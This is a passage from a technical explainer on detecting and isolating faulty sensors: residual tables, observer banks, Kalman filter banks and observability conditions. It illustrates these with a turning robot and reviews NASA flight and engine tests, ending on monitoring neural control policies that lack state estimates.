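If the compass reading jumps by 0.2 radians, the compass–gyroscope residual shifts by 14 standard deviations and the compass–motor residual by 8, while the gyroscope–motor residual doesn't change. This pattern matches only the compass column.

*Model-based fault diagnosis applied to an SI-Engine* (Frisk, 1996), a thesis on car engines, explains why the columns should differ by more than one missing alarm. Designers set thresholds high to avoid false alarms, so a residual that should trigger an alarm often doesn't. If one fault has the pattern 1, 1, 1 and another has 1, 0, 1, a single missed alarm can turn the first pattern into the second, and the software then identifies the wrong part as faulty. Frisk calls a table *strongly isolating* if missed alarms can never turn one column into another. The robot's table is strongly isolating. When the alarms match no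 column, Frisk suggests choosing the column that differs from them in the fewest places.

The number of sensors limits what such a table can contain. Frisk showed that with m sensors, a residual can in general be made insensitive to a total of at most m − 1 faults and unknown disturbances. The robot has two sensors, so each of its residuals can be made insensitive to only one fault.

The table also omits timing. A sudden gyroscope bias of 0.2 radians per second shifts the gyroscope–motor residual by 7 standard deviations, but only for one second, because after that both gyroscope readings contain the bias. The compass–gyroscope residual takes about a third of a second to cross a threshold of 4.5 standard deviations, and then stays above it. The correct pattern therefore lasts for about two thirds of a second. Afterwards the pattern is 1, 0, 0, which is equally close to the compass and gyroscope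 columns. The software has to store the earlier alarm to tell which sensor failed.

### Banks of observers

Several observers running side by side can produce the same kinds of pattern. Chen reports that Clark, Fosth and Walton used observers for fault detection in 1975, and that Clark later developed ways to isolate sensor faults with them. In Clark's *dedicated observer scheme*, each observer uses only one sensor. In the *generalised observer scheme*, associated with Frank's work in the 1980s, each observer uses all the sensors except one.

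Suppose the robot has a second compass, which makes three sensors and three observers. If compass 1 fails, the dedicated scheme gives one alarm, from the observer that uses compass 1. The generalised scheme gives two alarms, from the two observers that use compass 1. The third observer leaves out compass 1, so its state estimate is still correct and the controller can switch to it.

The dedicated scheme can identify several faulty sensors at once, whereas the generalised scheme assumes that only one is faulty. But Frisk points out that a single false alarm is enough for the dedicated scheme to identify a healthy sensor as faulty. Chen adds that dedicated residuals are difficult to design in practice and usually leave no freedom to make them robust to modelling errors. In the robot, for example, an observer with one sensor can check it only against the motor commands, so a heavy load can trigger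 alarms in all three dedicated observers. An observer with a compass and a gyroscope can use the kinematic relation between them, which holds whatever the load.

### A direction for each fault

A single observer can also isolate faults if its residual has several components. In *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, Beard (1971) designed the observer's gain so that each fault pushes the residual in a known direction. The software then looks for the fault whose direction is closest to the residual's. Beard proved that such an observer exists for any single failure in the part of the plant that the sensors can observe. Chen credits Beard with the idea of replacing duplicate hardware with analytical redundancy, and Jones extended the theory in 1973.

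The robot's two sensors measure its whole state, so the design is simple. Choose the gain K so that AK = A − λI, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Without noise, the equations for an observer's prediction error and residual become

e(k + 1) = λe(k) − (A − λI)f(k)

ν(k) = e(k) + f(k)

A compass jump of b gives the residual (b, 0), where the first number is the compass component and the second the gyroscope component. The residual shrinks by a factor of λ at each step but keeps its direction. A gyroscope bias of b starts as (0, b), and after k steps it has become

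(−bΔt(1 − λᵏ)/(1 − λ), bλᵏ)

The gyroscope component of the residual fades and a compass component replaces it, so the residual from this fault moves through a plane instead of staying on a line. With λ = 0.9, the gyroscope component of a bias of 0.1 radians per second falls below one noise width in about 0.3 seconds. A steady compass component of −0.02 radians remains, which a compass drifting at −0.1 radians per second would also produce.

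Frisk notes that fixing the directions uses up more of the designer's freedom than other observer methods do, which leaves less for rejecting disturbances.

### Competing models

*Multiple-model estimation* runs one Kalman filter for each possible explanation, such as "all healthy", "gyroscope biased" and "compass stuck". Chen attributes it to several groups working in the mid-1970s, including Willsky, Deyst and Crawford. At each sample, the software updates the probability pᵢ of each explanation according to how well that filter predicted the readings:

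new pᵢ ∝ old pᵢ × exp(−qᵢ/2) / √det Sᵢ

Here qᵢ is the filter's normalised innovation squared and Sᵢ is the innovation covariance it predicts. The software then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. NASA engineers later used a bank of filters on jet engines, with each filter designed for a fault in a different sensor.

The method gives probabilities instead of a yes-or-no table, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same readings. Their probabilities stay in the ratio they started with. For example, if gyroscope bias and compass drift predict the same readings, and an engineer assumes that the bias is three times as common, the odds will still be three to one after an hour.

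Bueno, Chow and colleagues, in *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, proposed a way to measure this kind of confusion before building anything. Their *cross-detection probability* is the chance that a test designed for one fault raises an alarm when a different fault occurs. For two faults with signatures pᵢ and pⱼ in residuals of unit variance, a fault j of size f raises the average of the test for fault i by

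f² × (Σ pᵢpⱼ)² / Σ pᵢ²

If the signatures of faults i and j do not overlap, the sum Σ pᵢpⱼ is zero and fault j does not affect the test for fault i. If the signatures are proportional, both tests respond equally strongly to fault j, so comparing them does not show which fault occurred.

### Three faults that the robot's readings can't settle

A constant compass bias b cannot be found once its onset has left the window. A robot with true heading h then gives the same compass readings as one with heading h + b and a healthy compass. The gyroscope readings and the effects of the motor commands also match, because neither depends on absolute heading.

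Chen found a similar problem in a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller balances upright. A lasting fault in one of three sensors moved the residual only briefly, and no choice of gain for a full-order observer made the response last. Chen pointed out that the plant remains disturbed in such cases and only the effect on the residual disappears, correcting some researchers who had said that the effect on the plant disappears. Passing the residual through a filter that adds up its recent values, with a memory of about 100 seconds, gave a satisfactory response to the simulated fault. On the robot, such a filter would preserve the evidence of a jump for longer, but it would have the same weaknesses as Chow's running total.

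*Compass drift and gyroscope bias.* If the compass drifts at a rate d, the readings are

compass: h + dt, gyroscope: ω

where ω is the true turn rate. Now write h′ = h + dt and ω′ = ω + d. The same readings become

compass: h′, gyroscope: ω′ − d

A healthy compass and a gyroscope with a bias of −d would give the same readings on a robot whose heading is h′, at every moment and for every motion. The motor commands could distinguish this explanation from the first only at the onset of the fault, because it requires the robot's turn rate to jump by d without a command. For a slow drift, that jump is far smaller than the gyroscope's noise.

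Feedback doesn't distinguish the two faults either. When the robot turns to follow a compass drifting at 0.001 radians per second, the compass reads 0.001 radians past the target, the gyroscope averages −0.001 radians per second and the commands average zero. If the compass is healthy and the gyroscope has a bias of −0.001 radians per second, the robot stands still, but all three values are the same as before. After 100 seconds, the robot with the drifting compass is 0.1 radians off course, and the one with the biased gyroscope is 0.001 radians off. Because the measurements match, a filter that always attributes the discrepancy to the gyroscope relies on an assumption about which fault is more likely.

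If a compass sticks while the robot is driving straight, its reading stays correct as long as the robot holds its heading. If something then pulls the robot slowly to one side, the gyroscope measures the turn, but the evidence of a compass fault can be weak. A pull of 0.005 radians per second shifts the ten-second compass–gyroscope residual by only 3 standard deviations, and after a minute the robot is 0.3 radians off course. The same readings would also fit a small gyroscope bias on a robot that is still driving straight.

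### How many sensors are enough?

Research on cyberattacks has generalized these limits. An attacker who controls a sensor can make it output any reading, so results that hold for every attack also hold for every sensor fault. These results depend on *observability*. A plant is observable from a set of sensors if their readings over time, together with the commands, uniquely determine its state.

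*On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) shows that for a linear plant without noise, software can detect any fault in up to s sensors if and only if the plant stays observable after the loss of any s of them. Isolating the faulty sensors requires the plant to stay observable after the loss of any 2s. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) and *Observability of linear systems under adversarial attacks* (Chong, Wakaiki and Hespanha, 2015) prove that this condition is necessary for recovering the plant's state despite s faulty sensors. Once the software has the true state, it can compare each sensor with it to find the faulty ones. Chong and colleagues had expected to need more than s sensors, and found it "somewhat unexpected" that they needed more than 2s.

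The reason for the factor of two is that a wrong explanation can blame different sensors from the right one:

1. Suppose two different motions of the plant explain the same readings, each with at most s faulty sensors.
2. Together, the two explanations blame at most 2s sensors. All the others are healthy in both.
3. Those other sensors therefore give the same readings for both motions.
4. If the plant is observable from the others alone, the two motions must be identical, which contradicts step 1.

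Conversely, if losing some set of 2s sensors makes the plant unobservable, the remaining sensors can't distinguish between two motions. If half of the 2s sensors give readings that match one motion and the other half give readings that match the other, either half could be the faulty one. For detection, one of the two explanations is that no sensor has failed, so the same argument needs the loss of only s sensors.

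On the robot, a compass can determine both heading and turn rate over time, but a gyroscope can never determine heading.

| Sensors | Can software detect any single sensor fault? | Can it isolate any single sensor fault? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 compass, 1 gyroscope | No | No |
| 1 compass, 3 gyroscopes | No | No |
| 2 compasses, 1 gyroscope | Yes | No |
| 3 compasses, 1 gyroscope | Yes | Yes |

The conditions apply to sensors that are faulty at the same time, with no earlier diagnosis. The aircraft voter with four pitch-rate sensors can identify two successive failures because it has already removed the first failed sensor when the second one fails.

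Chong and colleagues also turned the proof into a method. With N sensors, of which at most s are faulty, the software estimates the state from every group of N − s sensors. It compares each estimate with the estimates from all the smaller groups of N − 2s sensors within that group, and keeps the one that disagrees least with them. At least one of the smaller groups contains only healthy sensors, so an estimate that agrees with all of them must be right. Some learned models of the world select subsets of sensors in a similar way.

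The number of groups grows quickly. For 20 sensors with up to three faulty, there are 1,140 groups of 17 and 38,760 groups of 14. Lee and colleagues reduce the work by running one partial observer for each sensor and combining the observers' outputs. Checking a design in advance can also be hard. *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* (2018) studies how to find the smallest number of sensors whose loss makes a plant unobservable. This problem is NP-hard, and every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the system.

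Noise can mask a small fault, so it makes the boundary between detectable and undetectable faults less sharp. Lee and colleagues proved that when the condition for detection holds and the noise is bounded, a fault that stays below their alarm threshold can cause only a limited error in the state estimate. The limit is proportional to the noise, but it becomes large if the sensors left after a loss can barely determine the state. The robot with one compass doesn't meet the condition, so an undetected compass fault can cause an error of any size.

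### What changes if the fault is constant

These conditions are strict because they allow a fault to change in any way, including one that copies the plant's own motion. Real sensor faults rarely do that. If every fault is a constant bias, two explanations can give the same readings only if the motions they imply differ by a constant.

Suppose the cooling object from the Kalman filter example, which loses a tenth of its excess temperature at each step, has two thermometers. Isolating an arbitrary fault generally requires three, but two are enough to isolate a constant bias. As the object cools, the healthy thermometer's reading approaches the temperature of the surroundings, while the biased one stays above or below it by the amount of the bias. This test would miss a fault only if the fault also shrank by a tenth at each step. More generally, if a plant is observable and can't stay at a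 constant offset by itself, software can identify constant biases in all its sensors at once. This requires an accurate model, because an unmodelled heater that keeps the object slightly warm would look the same as a biased thermometer.

The same reasoning works for slow faults if the plant's own motions die out or oscillate much faster than the fault changes. The robot benefits less because its heading can stay at a constant offset indefinitely, so it would still need three compasses to isolate a constant compass bias. But if the engineer can rule out compass drift, a lasting compass–gyroscope residual on a turning robot with a working compass must come from the gyroscope, so one gyroscope is enough. If the compass can drift, the two faults can't be told apart on a robot without friction, because it can turn at a constant rate without a command. With friction, a steady turn needs a steady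 command, which could in principle separate the two faults. But at 0.001 radians per second, the command would be so small that a slightly uneven floor could hide it.

### Test motions

A robot can also move deliberately to help identify the faulty sensor. Suppose the compass reading is constant and the gyroscope reads −0.1 radians per second. The gyroscope may be biased, or the robot may really be turning while the compass is either stuck or drifting at +0.1 radians per second.

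The robot could add a turn of 0.5 radians per second to its present motion for one second, or stop with its wheels locked.

| Fault | Compass change, gyroscope average during the added turn | Compass change per second, gyroscope reading with wheels locked |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope biased | +0.5, +0.4 | 0, −0.1 |
| Compass drifting | +0.5, +0.4 | +0.1, 0 |
| Compass stuck | 0, +0.4 | 0, 0 |

*Angles are in radians and rates in radians per second. Noise is left out.*

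The turn exposes the stuck compass but can't separate compass drift from gyroscope bias, since the two give the same readings for every motion. Stopping separates them because the true turn rate is then known to be zero without relying on either sensor. It can also detect small drifts. A straight line fitted to ten seconds of compass readings has a slope with a standard deviation of about 0.00016 radians per second, so a drift of 0.001 radians per second stands out by more than 6 standard deviations. Neither test reveals a constant compass bias. For that, the robot needs an outside reference, such as a landmark in a known direction.

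Tests interfere with the robot's work. Suppose the robot is driving at 1 metre per second and shifts its target heading by 0.1 radians for two seconds. If the compass is healthy, the robot ends up on its old heading but 20 centimetres to one side. If the compass is stuck at the old target, the residual moves by 7 standard deviations by the end of the test, but the robot has turned by 0.2 radians and has no working compass to guide it back. If the robot tests once a minute, a frozen compass can go unnoticed for up to a minute. Testing less often would disturb the robot less but lengthen that delay.

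Chen calls test actions inadmissible during normal operation if they make the plant function incorrectly. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air to check its gyroscopes, and a chemical plant may spoil a batch if its operators change the temperature just to test a thermometer. Checks before departure avoid this problem but can't catch a fault that begins later. A robot can test for a stuck compass during turns it has to make anyway, so it needs fewer deliberate tests in a winding corridor than on a long straight run.

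## How have these methods performed on real aircraft and engines?

The robot's detection times are calculations that assume a correct model and well-behaved noise. NASA tested similar methods on real machines in two programmes. Between 1979 and 1981 it flew a fault detector on the F-8, a jet fighter it had converted to digital fly-by-wire. By 1987 it was running a bank of Kalman filters on a full-size F100, an engine used in the F-15 fighter. Both systems found most of the faults engineers inserted, usually within seconds. But those faults were mostly large and sudden, and neither programme ran long enough to measure a false-alarm rate.

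### Two sensors and a calculated third vote

Deckert, Desai and colleagues (1978) pointed out in *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification* that the third of three like sensors adds little except its vote, yet the operator has to buy and maintain it. Their design for the F-8 used pairs of like sensors and got the third vote from relations among different types of sensors.

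*Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis* (Deckert, 1983) describes the version of the fault detection system that flew. It monitored ten pairs of instruments, including gyroscopes, accelerometers and angle-of-attack vanes, about 17 times a second. It ran alongside the aircraft's existing fault logic and did not affect the controls.

Each type of sensor had a *bias failure magnitude*, the size of error that the designers wanted to detect. It had to exceed the errors of healthy instruments and be large enough for the isolation tests to work in cruising flight. It was 0.035 radians per second (2 degrees per second) for the pitch-rate gyroscopes and 0.2 g for the accelerometers.

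To detect a fault, the algorithm averaged the difference between the two sensors over a short window and compared the average with three quarters of the bias failure magnitude. That threshold lies midway between half the magnitude, which should not cause an alarm, and the full magnitude, which should. Noise is therefore equally likely to cause a mistake in either direction. If each sensor's noise has a standard deviation σ and B is the bias failure magnitude, a window of

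N = 2 × (4 × 3.65 × σ/B)²

readings keeps the probability of either mistake at about one in 10,000. If the robot had two compasses and a bias failure magnitude of 0.1 radians, four readings would be enough.

When the two sensors in a pair disagreed, the algorithm compared each one with a value calculated from other instruments. It checked gyroscopes against changes in the aircraft's measured attitude, and forward accelerometers against changes in airspeed. It checked the angle-of-attack vanes against the accelerometers, using stored data on lift and drag. If sensor 1 read higher than sensor 2, either sensor 1 was reading too high or sensor 2 was reading too low, so each sensor needed a test in only one direction.

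The test was a modified version of Wald's sequential test. For a sensor suspected of reading too high, each sample added

s(k) = m(k) × [r(k) − m(k)/2 − E(k)] / σ²

to a running sum. Here r is the residual, σ² is its noise variance, and m is the effect that an error equal to the bias failure magnitude would have on it. E is the *worst-case error*, the largest residual that model errors and ordinary sensor imperfections could plausibly cause at that moment. Wald's original test has no such term. With E included, a residual counts as evidence of a fault only when it exceeds the worst-case error by more than m/2.

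When a sensor's sum rose above zero, the algorithm marked the sensor as conditionally failed and gave priority to its partner. It declared the sensor failed when the sum passed 9.2, which is ln(10,000).

The worst-case error, E, changed with the manoeuvre, just as the adaptive threshold changed with the robot's turns. For a gyroscope, E allowed for a 5 percent scale error and a misalignment of 0.02 radians, among other things. One flight test combined a bias in the first pitch-rate gyroscope with a simulated misalignment of the second during a roll. The misalignment pushed the healthy second gyroscope's residual towards a fault reading, but the residual stayed below E. The algorithm correctly rejected the biased gyroscope after 1.3 seconds.

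If E was too small, the algorithm could identify a healthy sensor as faulty, but if it was too large, isolation could take prohibitively long. Flight data showed that the altitude check on the vertical accelerometers was less effective than the other checks, although the designers had expected it to be the best one at shallow bank angles. The altimeters lagged by about half a second and had a hysteresis of 10 to 30 metres, and the check had to allow for these errors.

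### What happened in flight

The algorithm flew 13 times and was revised several times during the series. On the last three flights, the pilot used a cockpit panel to insert simulated faults into the sensor data.

| Sensor | Inserted bias | Time to isolate the bias | Time to isolate a drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral accelerometer | 0.3 g | 0.30 s | 1.38 s |
| Roll-rate gyroscope | 0.13 rad/s | 0.48 s | 1.44 s |
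| Angle-of-attack vane | 0.053 rad | 0.54 s | 2.10 s |
| Pitch-rate gyroscope | 0.053 rad/s | 0.90 s | 1.80 s |
| Vertical accelerometer | 0.3 g | 6.51 s | 3.84 s |
| Longitudinal accelerometer | 0.3 g | 7.26 s | 3.60 s |

*Average times in nearly steady flight at Mach 0.6 and 6,100 metres. Each bias was 1.5 times the bias failure magnitude, and each drift grew by one bias failure magnitude per second.*

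The longitudinal accelerometer, which measures acceleration along the fuselage, took longest because its test relied on airspeed. Wind changes also affect airspeed, so the worst-case error had to include an allowance for them. In calm air, this allowance was about half the size of the inserted bias. The lateral accelerometer's test compared each reading directly with the side force predicted from aerodynamic data, so no change in speed had to build up first.

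The drifts in these tests were very fast. The error of an accelerometer drifting by 0.2 g per second exceeds the inserted bias after 1.5 seconds and keeps growing, which is why the algorithm isolated this drift sooner than the bias. The results give little indication of how the system would handle a drift that develops over hours.

Isolation could also take longer during manoeuvres. In a 3 g turn, the algorithm took 16 seconds to isolate a vertical accelerometer bias, partly because one of the pitch-rate gyroscopes read about 5 percent low. When a simulated fault halved a gyroscope's readings, the algorithm detected the disagreement during one pitching movement but identified the faulty gyroscope only during the next, because the first ended too soon. In tests with a 10 percent error in the lift data, it sometimes couldn't identify the faulty angle-of-attack vane, but it never identified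 the wrong one.

An angle-of-attack vane also had a real failure, caused by a break in the potentiometer that measured its position. The algorithm identified the faulty vane 24 seconds before the aircraft's existing software detected a problem, and that software could not have identified which of two vanes was wrong. On another occasion, a flight computer failed and all the readings it handled jumped to their negative limits. The algorithm rejected them all within 1.3 seconds.

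During hard turns, the algorithm had trouble isolating a bias in a vertical accelerometer. After extensive analysis, Deckert traced the problem to the two Mach meters, which measure airspeed relative to the speed of sound and shared the same pressure openings. Both appeared to read too low by Mach 0.05, exactly the bias failure magnitude for a Mach meter. Comparing the two meters could not reveal an error they shared, but the error corrupted the airspeed used to check the accelerometers. When Deckert removed the assumed error from the recorded data and reran the algorithm, it isolated the accelerometer fault without difficulty.

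The 1978 design by Deckert and colleagues partly guarded against errors shared by both sensors in a pair. It started tests against other types of sensor at regular intervals, even when the pair agreed, to look for influences such as heat that affect both sensors alike. The version that flew started those tests only after the pair disagreed.

Deckert warned that about nine hours of flight was too little to measure the rates of false and missed alarms accurately. Even if no false alarms occurred in nine hours, the true rate could still be as high as one every three hours, at 95 percent confidence. Deckert also concluded that determining whether a slow change in a residual came from a faulty sensor or a model error had mattered far more than having an optimal decision rule.

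### Seven Kalman filters on a jet engine

The F-8 had a pair of sensors to compare, whereas NASA's engine programme, Advanced Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation (ADIA), aimed to handle sensor failures with only one sensor for each quantity. *Full-scale Engine Demonstration of an Advanced Sensor Failure Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation* (Merrill, DeLaat and colleagues, 1987) describes the algorithm and its first engine tests. The algorithm monitored five measurements: fan speed, compressor speed, burner pressure, exhaust nozzle pressure, and fan turbine inlet temperature.

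One Kalman filter used all five sensors to supply estimates to the engine's controller. If its residual for any sensor exceeded a large fixed limit, such as 600 rpm for fan speed, the algorithm declared a "hard" failure at once.

Six more filters looked for smaller errors. One assumed that every sensor was healthy and used all five. Each of the others left out a different sensor, as in the generalised observer scheme. For each filter, the algorithm divided every residual by its expected standard deviation, squared the results and added them up. If W₀ is the sum for the filter that uses every sensor and Wᵢ is the sum for the filter that leaves out sensor i, the evidence against sensor i is

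W₀ − Wᵢ

A biased sensor disturbs every filter except the one that leaves it out, so W₀ − Wᵢ is largest for that sensor. The algorithm flagged the sensor with the largest of the five differences as faulty if that difference exceeded a threshold, so it detected and isolated the fault in one step.

At first, the designers calculated the threshold from sensor noise. They soon found that model errors during acceleration and deceleration mattered more. A threshold high enough for those periods was too high for steady running, so they made it rise whenever a signal inside the controller showed that the engine was changing speed.

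The accuracy of the filters depended on the engine model. *Advanced Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation of Sensor Failures in Turbofan Engines* (DeLaat and Merrill, 1990) describes a four-state linear model whose coefficients changed with the operating conditions. Its designers fitted the coefficients to more than 100 operating points across the flight envelope. For the tests, a separate device altered the sensor signals before they reached the computer, so the engineers could control the size and timing of each fault.

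| Measurement | Bias at full power | Drift at full power | Bias at half power | Drift at half power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan speed | 350 rpm | 125 rpm/s | None below 600 rpm | 200 rpm/s |
| Compressor speed | 350 rpm | 125 rpm/s | 350 rpm | 100 rpm/s |
| Burner pressure | 14 psi | 2.5 psi/s | 30 psi | 4 psi/s |
| Exhaust nozzle pressure | 3 psi | 0.6 psi/s | 5 psi | 0.9 psi/s |
| Turbine inlet temperature | 200 °F | 100 °F/s | 200 °F | 100 °F/s |

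*Smallest faults that the algorithm detected at 10,000 feet and Mach 0.6, ignoring sign. Full power excludes the afterburner. For the half-power tests, the engineers doubled the detection threshold to see how much performance would suffer.*

The fan turned at roughly 5,000 to 10,000 rpm, so 350 rpm at full power is an error of a few percent. Merrill (1988), in *Sensor Failure Detection for Jet Engines*, reports that the programme eventually covered eleven operating points, some supersonic, and that the algorithm detected each small bias in less than a tenth of a second.

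The drift figures need to be interpreted more cautiously. The engineers adjusted each drift until the algorithm detected it about five seconds after it began. The algorithm could detect a sudden error of 350 rpm, but a speed reading drifting at 125 rpm per second was more than 600 rpm off when it was detected, probably because the filters had followed part of the drift. An ageing thermometer that drifts by a few degrees a year would take decades to reach an error of 200 °F, the smallest temperature bias the algorithm could detect.

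One fault during the tests appears to have been real. While the engineers were testing a nozzle-pressure fault, the algorithm also reported a fault in the temperature sensor, whose signal had briefly behaved oddly. They suspected an amplifier and replaced it, and the problem did not return. Merrill notes that this was not conclusive proof of a hardware failure.

### Running an engine on estimates

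After isolating a fault, the ADIA algorithm accommodated it by replacing the bad reading with an estimate:

1. It set the faulty sensor's residual to zero in every filter, so that sensor could no longer correct any estimate.
2. For a small fault, it reset all seven filters to the state held by the filter that had left out the faulty sensor. This removed any error that the others had already absorbed.
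3. The controller used the estimate wherever it had previously used the reading.

The last step matters most for the part of the controller that removes lasting errors. This part normally used the sensor readings, but after a fault it drove the estimate to the target instead. If the estimate was too high by ε, the true value settled ε below the target, just as it would with a biased sensor. Accommodation therefore replaced the sensor's error with the model's error, which was usually smaller.

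Merrill measured this effect by comparing engine thrust before and after each substitution. For small biases, thrust changed by less than the critical level of 10 percent in all but one case. In that case, at 50,000 feet and Mach 1.8, the nozzle pressure was only 16.5 psi, and a model error of 2 psi changed the thrust by 12 percent.

The algorithm also handled sequences of faults, such as four sensors failing one after another about four seconds apart. In the most extreme test, the engineers removed all five engine measurements and commanded the engine to accelerate from idle to about 75 percent power and back. The engine did this with little or no overshoot, and in a later test at another operating point it reached full power. The controller still had measurements of the surrounding air and of its own valves and vanes, but it relied entirely on the model for the five engine quantities.

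This worked on an engine that closely matched its model. But engines differ and wear with use, so an estimate that isn't corrected with engine measurements can become less accurate over the years. Merrill describes a later navy programme, ARTERI, that tried to adjust the model to the individual engine. At the time, it had worked in simulation but not yet on a real engine.

The F-8 algorithm relied less on its model, because the aircraft could continue with one sensor of a pair after the algorithm rejected the other. The calculated value therefore had to be accurate only for the few seconds between detection and isolation. Deckert considered this a significant advantage over discarding both sensors and flying on a calculated value for the rest of the mission.

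### A frozen pressure reading on an F-15

The published ADIA results cover biases and drifts, and the faults available on the F-8 did not include a sensor stuck at a normal value. Myers, Baer-Riedhart and Maxwell (1985) did test stuck sensors, in *Fault Detection and Accommodation Testing on an F100 Engine*. They fitted valves to the pressure lines of an engine on an F-15 so the pilot could trap the air in a line and hold its reading constant, as ice might.

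The engine's production-style digital controller used a simpler form of analytical redundancy than ADIA. The controller calculated burner pressure in two ways from other measurements and compared the results with the sensor's reading. Because the calculations were rough, it allowed differences of up to 25 percent in steady running and 45 percent during rapid changes or afterburning.

In one test, the pilot froze the pressure reading at the fan inlet at 5,000 feet and climbed. The controller did not detect the fault until 25,000 feet, when the mismatch reached 25 percent. During an acceleration from Mach 0.8 to 1.35 with the afterburner on, it never detected the frozen reading, and the engine produced much less thrust than normal. Neither case was dangerous. Once the controller detected a fault and substituted a calculated value, pilots found that the engine responded almost normally.

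Ground tests exposed two worse problems. When Myers and colleagues simulated a broken burner-pressure line while the engine was accelerating, the pressure reading fell quickly. Before the mismatch reached 45 percent, a separate part of the software classified the fall as an engine stall and cut the fuel. The engine slowed below idle and stopped responding to the throttle, so the operators had to shut it down and restart it.

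The other problem was a programming error. One calculated pressure should have been about 870 psi, far enough from the true 290 to reveal the fault. But the software could only represent values up to 600 and started again from zero above that, so it used 270 and missed the fault.

### Why aircraft still vote

In commercial engines, analytical redundancy supplements duplicate sensors. Merrill identifies the Pratt & Whitney PW2037, which powers the Boeing 757, as the first engine in regular service to use it. The controller has two sensors for each of seven quantities. For two speeds and two pressures, it also calculates a value from other measurements, and this calculated value can settle a disagreement between the two sensors or replace both if they fail. This arrangement is similar to the one on the F-8.

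In *Analytical Sensor Redundancy Assessment*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Mulcare, Downing and Smith (1988) examined using an observer in an airliner's flight controls to break the tie when only two sensors of a type remained and they disagreed. For a system with paired components, they calculated that combining self-tests with an observer would cut the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight from about 0.9 percent to about 0.0004 percent. Self-tests alone barely reduced that probability. But they counted a pair of sensors as working whenever either one worked, which assumes that the observer always picks the right one.

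Mulcare and colleagues also described the drawbacks an airline would accept in exchange for fewer sensors. The observer needs an accurate model of the aircraft throughout the flight, so the software has to keep updating the model as speed, altitude and weight change. The extra code makes the flight software more complex, and engineers have to test the modified system again before regulators can approve it. In their view, whether the savings would justify this work depends on cost over the aircraft's lifetime.

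A voter avoids most of these difficulties. It compares sensors that measure the same quantity, so it needs no model of the aircraft and works the same way at every speed and altitude. The final model-based algorithm for the F-8 took painstaking analysis of recorded flight data to develop, and Deckert considered any method that needed similar effort for each aircraft or each replacement sensor impractical for a fleet.

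Airliners flying in 2026, such as the A330, still rely mainly on voting among three or more sensors for critical measurements. Analytical checks, such as the take-off check on the 737 MAX's angle-of-attack vanes, fill particular gaps.

Small drones have less room for duplicate sensors, so they depend more on models. PX4 and ArduPilot, for example, use Kalman filters and innovation gates.

Satellites commonly use a Kalman filter to estimate gyroscope bias from a star tracker, and they often carry spare units. A star tracker is a camera that determines orientation from the positions of stars. If the on-board checks can't resolve a fault, a satellite can usually enter a safe mode and wait for engineers on the ground to investigate. An airliner in flight can't wait, which is another reason to prefer a check that identifies the faulty sensor within a second or so.

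Evidence on false alarms is still limited. Merrill reports that the F-15 engine controller raised none during an earlier flight programme and never switched unnecessarily to its backup. However, its tolerances were 25 to 45 percent, which also caused it to fail to detect a frozen sensor during 20,000 feet of climb. The ADIA algorithm had much tighter thresholds and raised no false hard-failure alarms in its first engine tests, but those tests used a single engine in a ground facility. Testing alone can't show that a system meets the standard for critical flight controls, which is less than one dangerous error in a billion hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion hours without such an error.

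## What is missing when a neural policy has no state estimate?

The monitors on the F-8 and the F100 compared sensor readings with calculated values. An *end-to-end policy*, a neural network that turns sensor readings or their recent history directly into actions, provides no such values. Engineers often train one by *reinforcement learning*, in which the network tries actions, usually in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts it to increase a numerical reward. The reward measures how well the robot does its task, so the network can score well without producing a state estimate.

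Most autonomous racing drones have relied on explicit state estimation, according to *Dream to Fly* (2025). In *Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2024) flew a drone without it, using camera images, at up to 40 km/h. The policy in *SkyDreamer*, by Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025), uses simplified camera images, gyroscope readings and measured motor speeds to command a drone's four motors 90 times a second. The drone reached about 21 metres a second (76 km/h).

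### The two designs, part by part

Suppose the robot's controller consists of a Kalman filter followed by the steering formula. An engineer replaces both with a neural network that receives the target heading and the last second of compass and gyroscope readings. With healthy sensors, the two controllers might drive the robot identically, but only the first gives a fault monitor a state estimate.

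| Part | Kalman filter and steering formula | End-to-end policy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted measurement | Calculated at every step | None |
| Expected size of the prediction error | Innovation covariance S | None |
| Separate path for each sensor | One column of the gain K per sensor | None; the network mixes its inputs |
| Place to substitute an estimate | The input to the steering formula | Only the sensor inputs |
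| Raw readings and issued commands | Available | Available |
| Laws of motion | Apply | Apply |

Without a state estimate, there is no predicted compass reading to subtract from the measured one, so the innovation cannot be computed. The innovation covariance S is also missing, and it is needed to judge whether a difference of 0.05 radians is large.

In a Kalman filter, setting a sensor's column of the gain matrix K to zero removes that sensor, and the estimate remains usable if the other sensors are good enough. An engineer can also set a neural policy's compass input to zero, but zero is a valid heading, so a policy trained only with a working compass would steer as if its heading were zero.

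The F100's controller could run on estimates because its control law accepted them in place of readings. The neural policy accepts only readings, so software outside the policy has to calculate a substitute reading. Recovery is also harder if the policy has memory. After a small fault, the F100 algorithm reset its filters to the state of the filter that had not used the faulty sensor. A single policy has only one memory, and the bad readings have already affected it by the time an alarm is raised.

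An outside monitor is still possible because the parity residual r = w(Y − Hu) is computed from the readings, the commands and a model of the plant, without using the rule that chose the commands. The robot's compass–gyroscope residual therefore responds to a gyroscope bias the same way whether a formula or a neural network is steering.

The policy's behaviour affects how well the monitor works. If the policy rarely turns, there are few chances to detect a frozen compass. Abrupt movements make timing errors larger, so the monitor needs a higher threshold. Verraest and colleagues' policies often learned to switch the motors between full power and off, until the team added a penalty for abrupt changes.

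### Physical readings and images

An outside monitor is easier to build when the policy receives a few physical readings. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) studied a walking policy for a simulated four-legged robot that uses joint angles, joint speeds, body rotation rates, the direction of gravity and foot contacts. Many of these are related in known ways. Each joint's speed is the rate of change of its angle, so each of the 12 joints provides one check. The gyroscope's roll and pitch rates determine how the direction of gravity should change relative to the body.

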